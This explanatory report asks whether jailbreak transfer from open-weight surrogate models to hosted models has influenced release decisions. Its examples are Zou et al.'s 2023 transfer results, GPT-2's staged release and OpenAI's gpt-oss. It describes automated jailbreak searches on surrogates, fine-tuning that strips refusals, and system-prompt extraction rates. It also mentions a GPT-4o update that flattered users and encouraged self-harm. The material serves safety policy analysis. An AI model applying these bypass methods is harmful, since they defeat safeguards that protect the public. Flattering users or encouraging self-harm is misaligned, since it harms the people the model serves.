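# Whether jailbreak transfer to closed models has shaped any model-release decision

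## Attack transfer and how models are released

Attack transfer happens when an attack developed on one AI model also works on another. It matters for model releases because companies release language models in two ways. Anyone can download some models and run them on their own machines. Other models stay on the developer's servers, and users reach them only through a product or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. An attacker can't look inside a model on a company's servers, but can find an input that gets past a downloadable model's safeguards and then try it on the company's model.

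If jailbreaks found on downloadable models transfer to closed models often enough, each downloadable release makes other developers' closed models a little easier to attack, which might give a developer a reason to withhold, delay or change a release. Showing that a developer has acted on that reason requires records of release decisions, because transfer could work very well without having influenced any of them.

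### Weights, refusals and jailbreaks

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model, or closed model, is one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own product or API. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the term tends to overstate how much has been disclosed, since many developers publish the weights but not the training data or full code. The missing data and code hardly matter for attack transfer, because the weights are enough to develop an attack.

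Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons or malware. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. NIST, the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting" attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), meaning that the attacker is the user and needs only the ability to send queries. For a while, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, trying one phrasing after another.

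An attacker using a hosted model sees only its outputs, and every attempt passes through the developer's servers, where the company can log it, limit the number of tries and close the account. Security researchers call this a black-box setting. An attacker who has the weights (a white-box setting) can calculate how a change in the input would shift the output, so a program can do the searching for jailbreaks that people used to do by guesswork. The company also doesn't see these attempts.

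Someone who wants harmful output from an open-weight model does not need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning, or further training on data they choose, can remove the model's refusals altogether. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their refusals. A jailbreak found on an open-weight model therefore matters mainly because it may also work on other models. The attacker develops it on one or more open-weight models, called surrogates, and then tries it on the hosted model that is the real target.

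Researchers can only partly explain why an input that works on one model also works on another company's model. The literature that NIST reviews, much of it on image classifiers, suggests that separately trained models learn similar boundaries between kinds of input. According to the same literature, how well an attack transfers depends partly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the surrogate is.

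### The 2023 experiment

The worry about chatbots in particular dates from July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described an automatic search for "universal" jailbreaks, in which one piece of added text works across many different forbidden requests. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that roughly half of a set of short toxic prompts developed on GPT-2, an open-weight model, also worked on OpenAI's davinci-002. To their knowledge, though, nobody had previously shown that automatically generated universal jailbreaks transfer reliably to a wide range of models.

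Their surrogates were two open-weight chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, each in a version with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Their hosted targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the versions of March 2023, Anthropic's Claude 1 (the "instant" version) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM 2. They put 388 harmful requests to each target and measured the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that the model answered. These are the rates, in percent, that Zou and colleagues tabulate:

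| Hosted model | Request alone | With text developed on Vicuna | With text developed on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several texts works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

People quote the last column, which is the most generous to the attacker because it counts a request as answered if any one of the attack texts worked. The test was even looser for PaLM 2, where Zou and colleagues checked eight outputs per request and counted a success if any complied. Some figures in their text don't quite match the table (84% for both GPT models in one place, 87.9% and 53.6% in another), so the table is safer to cite. "Answered" means that the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, so the rate measures how often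 refusals failed, not whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm.

Even with those discounts, the same few texts broke GPT-3.5 on most requests and Claude 2 on almost none. Zou and colleagues offer an explanation that matters for release decisions. Vicuna's developers had trained it on responses from ChatGPT, which at the time meant GPT-3.5, so Vicuna was in some sense a distilled copy of one of the targets. Research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. On this account, GPT-3.5 did badly because the attackers had developed their texts on Vicuna. Zou and colleagues propose that someone test this by building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rates rise.

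They also consider less alarming readings. The newer models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, resisted the attacks better than GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, which might mean that ordinary safety training was already helping. Claude's chat product, unlike its API, seemed to filter incoming text before it reached the model, and this may have reduced some of the attacks' success against Claude. The attacks also transferred to models that probably had little in common with Vicuna, such as PaLM 2, so similarity to Vicuna can't fully explain the transfer. Zou and colleagues suspect that some transfer is to be expected between models trained on similar sources.

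If relatedness between models explains much of why attacks transfer, some open-weight releases help attackers more than others. A model trained on a hosted system's outputs, or built by the same company from the same data, would be a better surrogate for attacking that system than an unrelated model. A company that runs a hosted model and also publishes weights would have particular reason to care about this.

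Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected this to stop the specific examples in the paper from working, but said it was unclear whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They defended publication by arguing that handmade jailbreaks already circulated widely, so theirs added little harm for the time being. In discussing broader impact, they asked whether such attacks should limit what people use language models for, but didn't suggest that developers stop publishing weights.

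These results all date from 2023 and come from hosted models that their developers have since replaced, so the percentages should not be taken to describe models now in service. Defences have also improved. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that success rates fell over time for prompt injection, a related kind of attack, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure covers attacks of all sorts, so it is weak evidence about transfer. The route itself has lasted. NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats it as established that open-weight models are a feasible way to attack closed systems that offer only API access, because attacks transfer from one to the other.

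### What a developer can choose

Companies have more options than fully open and fully closed releases. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. Only the developer uses a fully closed model. Hosted and API access let outsiders send requests without getting the weights. Downloadable access makes a model open-weight, and a fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses the same scale to argue that open versus closed is a false dichotomy, and places what people usually call open source in the downloadable and fully open levels.

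Only those two levels give an attacker a full surrogate. The distinction is slightly less clear in practice because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, which NIST counts as a form of control over the model.

The levels also differ in whether the developer can reverse a release. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that a company offering a model through an API can monitor use, limit request rates, block users and shut down misuse. It can also withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times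 a month. A developer can stop distributing weights, but it has no reliable way to withdraw copies that others already hold.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It concludes that developers should set the warning levels they check before release more conservatively for open weights. Transfer adds to this asymmetry. The developer of a hosted model can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it, but nobody can take back the open surrogate model on which attackers will develop the next one.

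Staged release is the usual compromise. The developer makes a model available in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions each time, and watches what happens in between. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text generator announced in February 2019. As OpenAI recounts in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it published the smallest version at once and held back the larger ones, citing fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, and later the 774 million and 1.5 billion parameter versions, after finding minimal evidence of misuse and learning more about the beneficial uses. OpenAI thus publicly attributed a delayed release to concern about misuse, but the concern was about what people would do with GPT-2's own text. Casper and colleagues now recommend a variant for open-weight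 models, in which the developer begins with partial access and can still revise its safeguards or plans before releasing the weights.

### Marginal risk

Developers and regulators arguing over whether to publish model weights mostly focus on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for assessing it. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The remaining steps are to assess what evidence there is that open models add to the risk, how easily new defences could counter any added risk, and which assumptions the analysis depends on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure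 to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six.

All seven studies concern what people do with an open model's own output, and none deals with using an open model to attack a closed one. However, the procedure can be applied to such attacks fairly easily. The threat is a user who wants a hosted model to answer a forbidden request. The existing risk includes handmade jailbreaks, automated methods that need only query access, and every surrogate model already in circulation. The existing defences include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. Given these risks and defences, the added risk from one more open-weight model is the increase in attack success on the hosted model that it makes possible, which can be called surrogate uplift.

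The 2023 table allows a crude estimate of how much an extra surrogate helps an attacker. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to Vicuna as a surrogate, the success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% against Claude 1 and from 34.3% to 47.4% against GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% against GPT-4. An attacker who gains a surrogate can still use the old attack, so the uplift against GPT-4 is best read as zero. These numbers are weak evidence, because the experiment wasn't designed to measure uplift and they compare the better of two texts developed on Vicuna alone with a single text developed on both models. They do make it plausible that the value of an extra surrogate varies enormously with the target.

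Judging models by marginal risk tends to favour release, because the more surrogates are already public, the less risk the next one should add, unless it is more closely related to some hosted model than any before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same concept but warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in overall risk. Each developer in a long series could truthfully report a negligible increase while the total kept rising.

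Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, cannot handle unforeseen risks, and does not bring about cooperation between companies where a defence requires it. The lack of cooperation is a problem for transfer attacks because the company that publishes the weights is often not the one whose hosted model is attacked, and it may never hear of the harm. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models and run hosted ones, so they could be in either position.

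## What would show that transfer shaped a release

A developer may delay a release for reasons other than transfer, so a reader has to look at the reasons the developer has given. Some records of those reasons are much better evidence than others.

### Four possible findings

The clearest evidence would be a developer stating that it withheld, delayed or altered a release at least partly because of transfer. For example, it might have held the weights back until it had hardened its hosted model against attacks developed on them, or trained the open-weight model on different data so that attacks developed on it would transfer less well.

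A developer might instead test for transfer and judge the added risk small. The test would have to measure surrogate uplift, which means attacking a hosted model both with and without the new model among the surrogates. Pointing out that plenty of surrogates already exist is an argument, perhaps a good one, but it shouldn't be recorded as a test. Kapoor and colleagues say of the misuse studies they reviewed that an incomplete assessment isn't necessarily flawed, but can't by itself show that open models add risk. By the same reasoning, a developer's untested reassurance can't show that its model adds no risk.

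Transfer could also count in favour of release. Outside researchers who have the weights could find attacks that also break hosted models and report them before criminals use them. Tse and colleagues list realistic attack testing among the benefits of open weights, but they don't extend the point to the security of other companies' hosted models.

A search may find no mention of transfer. This result covers only the documents checked, so the accurate wording is "none found" rather than "none exists".

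### What people mistake for transfer

Developers describe several other dangers in much the same vocabulary, so searching for the word "transfer" doesn't help much. In August 2019, for example, OpenAI mentioned research on "detection transfer", meaning how well methods for spotting machine-written text carry over from one language model to another. The table gives an invented sentence for attack transfer and one for each of the four subjects most easily confused with it.

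| Subject | What a developer might write | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of the open-weight model itself | "The model refused 97% of requests containing known jailbreaks." | Transfer absent. The developer tested the model it is releasing. |
| Malicious fine-tuning | "After we trained it on harmful data, the model stayed below our biological risk threshold." | Transfer absent. The developer tested what the open model can do once someone modifies it. |
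| Copying a hosted model through its outputs | "We hide the model's full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it." | Transfer absent. The concern is imitation. |
| Theft of weights | "We delayed the launch to improve security around the weights." | A delay for a stated reason, but the reason is theft. |
| Attack transfer | "We held back the weights because jailbreaks developed on them also worked on our hosted model." | Transfer given as a reason to withhold. |

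Jailbreak tests are the easiest evidence to misread. The usual method is to insert a known jailbreak into a forbidden request and check the response, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes for its own open-weight models. People often wrote these jailbreaks for other models, so they have literally transferred. But the test targets the open-weight model and doesn't show whether publishing its weights would make any hosted model easier to break.

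Malicious fine-tuning changes the model, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for training an open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The two could overlap if an attacker fine-tuned an open-weight model to behave like a hosted one, so that jailbreaks found on the first were more likely to work on the second. A developer that studied this would be studying transfer only if it also tested those jailbreaks on the hosted model.

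Copying usually happens through distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Solaiman and colleagues also list the theft of model information among the risks of offering an API. A copy can also make a good surrogate, so a developer that worries about copying may have transfer in mind. But a reader shouldn't assume so unless the developer makes the connection.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak of weights as at least as hard to undo as an open release. But someone who steals a hosted model's weights can search for jailbreaks directly on that model, so they don't need a surrogate.

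### How far each kind of evidence goes

The best evidence is a reason that the developer gives in the release document, because the people who made the decision are explaining it at the time and connecting the reason to what they did. Such a statement proves that the developer was willing to give that reason in public, but not that it was the only reason or the most important one.

A reported test is the next best evidence after a stated reason, and can be just as good if the developer connects the result to the decision. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make that connection in their gpt-oss paper, where they write that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Without that sentence, readers would know that OpenAI had run the tests but not whether the results affected the decision. Tests also have an advantage over stated reasons because other people can try to repeat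 them.

Filings to regulators are public, and companies tend to word them carefully. But companies write them to influence policy, often years after the releases they describe. If a developer told a regulator that transfer was a problem for open-weight models in general, that would show the developer knew about the problem, but not that it had handled any particular model differently.

Press statements can be quite specific about why a release was delayed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would delay publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai said the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release at once. This is good evidence of a delay for a stated safety reason, but that reason was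 the model's own hacking ability, not jailbreak transfer. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He isn't an entirely independent observer, because Concordia AI and Z.ai use the GLM-5.3 release as a positive example in a framework they wrote together.

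An insider may know of a reason that the company never published. Outsiders can rarely check such accounts, so much depends on how close the person was to the decision. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which discusses accusations that OpenAI was after hype, discloses that its author had interned there. The internship ended in August 2017, about eighteen months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so the author knew some of the people involved but did not witness the decision.

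Timing alone is the weakest evidence. If a company launches a hosted model and publishes the weights of a related model six months later, it may have spent those months checking whether attacks transferred between the two, but there are many other explanations. For example, the *Standards Profile* recommends that all developers who plan to publish weights start with closed or restricted access and wait to see whether serious harms emerge. A developer following that advice would leave the same gap even if it had never considered transfer.

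### When an omission is informative

If a developer lists the questions that decided a release and transfer isn't among them, that is some evidence that transfer didn't shape the decision. For example, the gpt-oss model card says that OpenAI investigated two questions in addition to its standard capability tests. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to a dangerous level of capability, and the other was whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Neither involves attacks on hosted models.

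The framework by Tse and colleagues provides more general evidence, because Z.ai helped write it and it covers what developers should consider before publishing weights. The misuse risks it lists include the developer's loss of oversight, the removal of safeguards, and AI-generated content that nobody can reliably label. The closest it comes to transfer is a warning that flaws in an open model, including its vulnerability to attack, can spread to the many applications built on it. But those applications contain the open model or its descendants, whereas transfer concerns a separate model that another company may have trained. The framework also suggests that developers monitor abuse of comparable hosted systems to learn how people might be misusing open ones, but it does not consider whether attacks developed on open models also work on hosted ones.

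Tse and colleagues say they leave out two other categories, loss of control and systemic risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make these worse. They give no reason for leaving out transfer. This suggests that they didn't regard transfer as a separate question for developers to ask, rather than that they considered it and ruled it out. The omission is much weaker evidence about what Z.ai discussed before any particular release.

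If a developer publishes only a short model card with benchmark scores and a licence, and gives no reasons for releasing the model, its failure to mention jailbreak transfer is not evidence that transfer played no part in the decision. The same is true if the developer says only that it considered "safety". The omission is more informative when the developer discusses other risks in enough detail that transfer would naturally have appeared alongside them.

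Even an informative omission shows only that transfer wasn't among the reasons the developer chose to publish. The developer may never have thought of transfer, may have considered and dismissed it, or may have preferred not to advertise a way of attacking its products.

### GPT-2 as a control case

The staged release of GPT-2 is a useful control because OpenAI explained its reasons for the delay as it went along, leaving an unusually full record.

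In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it was withholding the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code. It was worried about fake news, impersonation, abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would reduce the number of groups likely to do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It also said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

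When OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in May 2019, it listed what it had considered, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others might publish something similar, evidence of actual use, and the demand for beneficial uses. It judged this version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already build its equivalent.

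In August OpenAI released the next larger version of GPT-2 and said it might still withhold the full model if a research partner reported a worrying finding or if people used the newly released version maliciously. Researchers at Cornell University, one of those partners, had already found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models generally.

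OpenAI released the full model in November and described the findings that had reassured it. In another Cornell study, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, though it had found no code, documentation or actual cases of misuse. But it also reported that another partner had shown extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and that OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone.

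The evidence of low misuse is incomplete because OpenAI mostly monitored public forums, and it conceded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that criminal groups or governments could be working out of sight. Some critics doubted OpenAI's stated reason from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and the accusations of hype discussed by KDnuggets date from the following weeks. OpenAI later answered part of this criticism by publishing evidence about misuse and explaining how it had used that evidence, but its documents can't settle whether publicity was also a motive.

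GPT-2 also shows that timing can be misleading and can't by itself establish why a company released a model. Other groups had released larger language models between August and November, so one could reasonably infer that OpenAI published its own because holding it back had become pointless, especially since in May it had counted replication by others as a factor. But OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan in order to give the community a complete example of a staged release.

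Five years later OpenAI (2024) described the decision again in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was gathering views on open model weights. According to the comment, the company had worried about uses such as phishing emails, saw no significant misuse, and so released the model. This account is accurate, but it omits the partners' research, the credibility scores and the question of replication, which makes the decision look simpler than it was.

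On the scale of findings, GPT-2 counts as a release that OpenAI delayed for a stated reason other than jailbreak transfer. This isn't evidence of how developers regard transfer today, because OpenAI had no hosted model of its own for anyone to attack in 2019. Its first product was the API it launched in 2020.

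## OpenAI's gpt-oss release

For more than five years after GPT-2, OpenAI published no new language model weights. On August 5, 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets people use and modify them almost freely. Unlike in 2019, OpenAI was by then selling access to hosted models such as GPT-4o and o3, so an open-weight model that helped people find jailbreaks could have hurt its own products.

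The new models were also convenient surrogates. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI published a model card, an announcement and a research paper with them, and one of its outside reviewers later published its own account. If transfer influenced the release, the evidence would probably be in these documents.

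### The delays of mid-2025

OpenAI postponed the release twice that summer and gave a safety reason only for the second delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release the model before the end of June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*, he first put it off until later in the summer because researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time.

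In July, about a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it again. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as writing that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), wrote that "this one can't be deprecated". Altman gave no new date, but the models came out less than four weeks later.

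The July postponement is therefore a delay for a stated safety reason, like Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3. Altman didn't name the high-risk areas. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* mentions his statement next to the fine-tuning tests that OpenAI described in August, and those tests are the most likely explanation. They covered biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI was still adding rival models to its comparisons partway through. But neither the card nor the announcement mentions the delay, so the connection is an inference. There isn't even this indirect evidence that jailbreak transfer influenced the delay. Altman and Clark were worried about releasing a model that OpenAI couldn't take back, and neither mentions hosted models in the press quotes.

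### What OpenAI asked before it released the weights

OpenAI assesses its models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The important threshold is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in all three categories.

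OpenAI also concluded that attackers could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and that releasing it would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

OpenAI probably chose these questions because it couldn't recall the weights or add protections to them after release. If fine-tuning had pushed the model to High, OpenAI would have struggled to justify publishing the weights.

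In the card, OpenAI also quotes its 2024 comment to US regulators, in which it argued that developers should test for the ways a malicious party could modify an open-weight model. A developer who tests only modified versions of its model will miss jailbreak transfer, because an attacker can use the unmodified model as the surrogate.

Even so, OpenAI examined what malicious fine-tuning would do more than its competitors visibly did. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, called the model card unique for this reason and complained that Meta and DeepSeek release weights without any visible attempt to do the same.

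### The fine-tuning study

To answer the question about fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the answers one wants). The attacker can collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing time, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To play this attacker, the researchers used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

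OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology data, giving it access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles from hacking competitions.

The fine-tuned biology version of gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High threshold, by one point on a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, but did worse than o3 on the researchers' other biology benchmarks. On separate tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model.

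The fine-tuned gpt-oss was usually stronger than other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those other models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could get from them. Without fine-tuning, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Cybersecurity training achieved little. Every version of gpt-oss matched o3 or did worse, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't improve its performance.

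In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. In the card, OpenAI simply answers no to the question of whether it would be a significant advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the study less reassuringly, noting that gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's closed frontier model on the tacit-knowledge test and that the best models were within five points of expert performance. On that test, Wallace and colleagues put their fine-tuned model a point ahead of o3, while the card puts o3 slightly ahead, possibly because the paper used a near-final version of the model and the card used the released one.

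Like the paper, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) links these results to the release decision, stating that they "informed our decision to release the gpt-oss models". But the results came from a test of fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues list as a limitation that they judged a model's contribution to marginal risk only by its evaluation scores. They say other factors might matter, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or run and how often it makes things up. They don't mention how useful it is for attacking other models, which would have fit on this list.

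### The hosted model as a baseline

The possibility of jailbreaking hosted models did affect the study's choice of baseline. Wallace and colleagues judged what gpt-oss would add by comparing it with what attackers could already get from OpenAI's hosted models. The ordinary o3 refuses many harmful biology questions, so its scores would understate what a determined attacker could extract. For the biology tests they therefore used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which doesn't refuse. They describe it as an upper bound on what someone could achieve by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. For cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

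This is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but it can't detect transfer. If jailbreaks worked on 40% of harmful requests to o3 before the release and on 60% afterwards, because attackers now had gpt-oss to practise on, the surrogate uplift would be 20 percentage points. But in the study's baseline, o3 is assumed to answer every request both before and after the release, so the uplift is zero by assumption.

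The assumption also makes gpt-oss look safer relative to o3, because the more an attacker can supposedly already get from o3, the less a new model adds. OpenAI based its claim about the biological frontier on the comparison with other open-weight models, which doesn't have this problem.

OpenAI could have justified ignoring transfer to o3, which was itself below High. Even a complete jailbreak of o3 wouldn't have given an attacker help at the level OpenAI was most worried about. That reasoning doesn't apply to ChatGPT Agent, another hosted product, which OpenAI was already treating as High in biology. Refusals and filters keep a model's dangerous capabilities from the public, so a surrogate that helped attackers get past those safeguards could matter a great deal. Wallace and colleagues mention ChatGPT Agent's High rating as a reason to evaluate the biology capabilities of gpt-oss carefully,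 but they don't ask whether gpt-oss could help someone jailbreak ChatGPT Agent.

### How closely gpt-oss resembles OpenAI's hosted models

Zou and colleagues suspected that attacks transfer better between related models. If they were right, OpenAI had reason to ask how closely gpt-oss was related to its hosted models, and its own documents suggest the link was fairly close.

OpenAI states that the gpt-oss tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, a smaller hosted reasoning model. Those models would therefore split a string of odd-looking text found on gpt-oss in much the same way, which could plausibly help with the kind of automated attack that Zou and colleagues described. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to reason with techniques similar to those it used for o3, and says this gave gpt-oss a personality similar to that of the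 models in ChatGPT. It reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training data. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss went through OpenAI's latest safety training methods and datasets.

None of this proves that gpt-oss is a good surrogate. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it trained gpt-oss on the outputs of its hosted models, the relationship that Zou and colleagues thought mattered for Vicuna. Similar methods can still produce models with different weaknesses. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in "similar" closed ones, and it's hard to think of another company's open-weight model that would be more similar to o4-mini than gpt-oss is.

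OpenAI tested gpt-oss and o4-mini against the same family of jailbreaks. The table gives the share of responses that OpenAI's automated graders did not consider unsafe, so higher is better.

| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
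| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

The larger model always scores within 1.5 percentage points of o4-mini, and the smaller within two. OpenAI concludes that both are relatively robust to known jailbreaks. The similar scores don't show that jailbreaks transfer between the models, because two models can fail equally often on completely different inputs. Measuring transfer requires counting how many of the inputs that jailbreak gpt-oss also jailbreak o4-mini. OpenAI presumably had the data to work this out, but the model card gives only totals. Even that count would have covered only jailbreaks already in circulation, and the more important question was whether people could use gpt-oss to find new ones.

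Other tests make the similarity look weaker. In the card, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. For example, gpt-oss-120b kept its hidden instructions secret in 83.2% of attempts to extract them, compared with 99.3% for o4-mini. Outside researchers later found a larger gap in tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% of the time and that the model was substantially less safe than every proprietary model tested, including GPT-5.2. This result casts some doubt on OpenAI's announcement, which promised developers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models", although GPT-5.2 is a newer model and agent tasks differ from the chat requests in the table.

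The hosted models also have more protection around them. OpenAI says in the card that developers may need to add their own safeguards to replicate those built into its products. A jailbreak that worked on both gpt-oss and o4-mini might still have failed against ChatGPT. OpenAI might have considered this a good reason not to worry about transfer, but if so, it didn't publish the reasoning.

In the card, the paper and the announcement, OpenAI reports no test of surrogate uplift against its own hosted models, though it could easily have run one. It also doesn't mention transfer as a reason for or against the release. The finding is "none found", which is fairly informative because OpenAI discussed the risks of open weights in detail. This finding applies only to the two models released in August 2025. OpenAI's later open-weight releases, such as the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, need a separate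 check.

### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI had three outside parties review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They received an early draft of the paper and non-public details of the training data and tests, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as high urgency. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory protocols and built a new test from protocols that had never appeared online.

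METR made 17 of the recommendations. By its account, OpenAI would accept a recommendation only if it would help draw out dangerous capabilities or add evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR focused on whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss-120b to High. It states that it did not attempt a full assessment of the model's capabilities or evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI accurately announced that external experts reviewed the methodology, but their review doesn't imply that they endorsed the release.

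METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to how the paper had changed between draft and publication, and METR says it did so without changing its conclusions. METR still criticises OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

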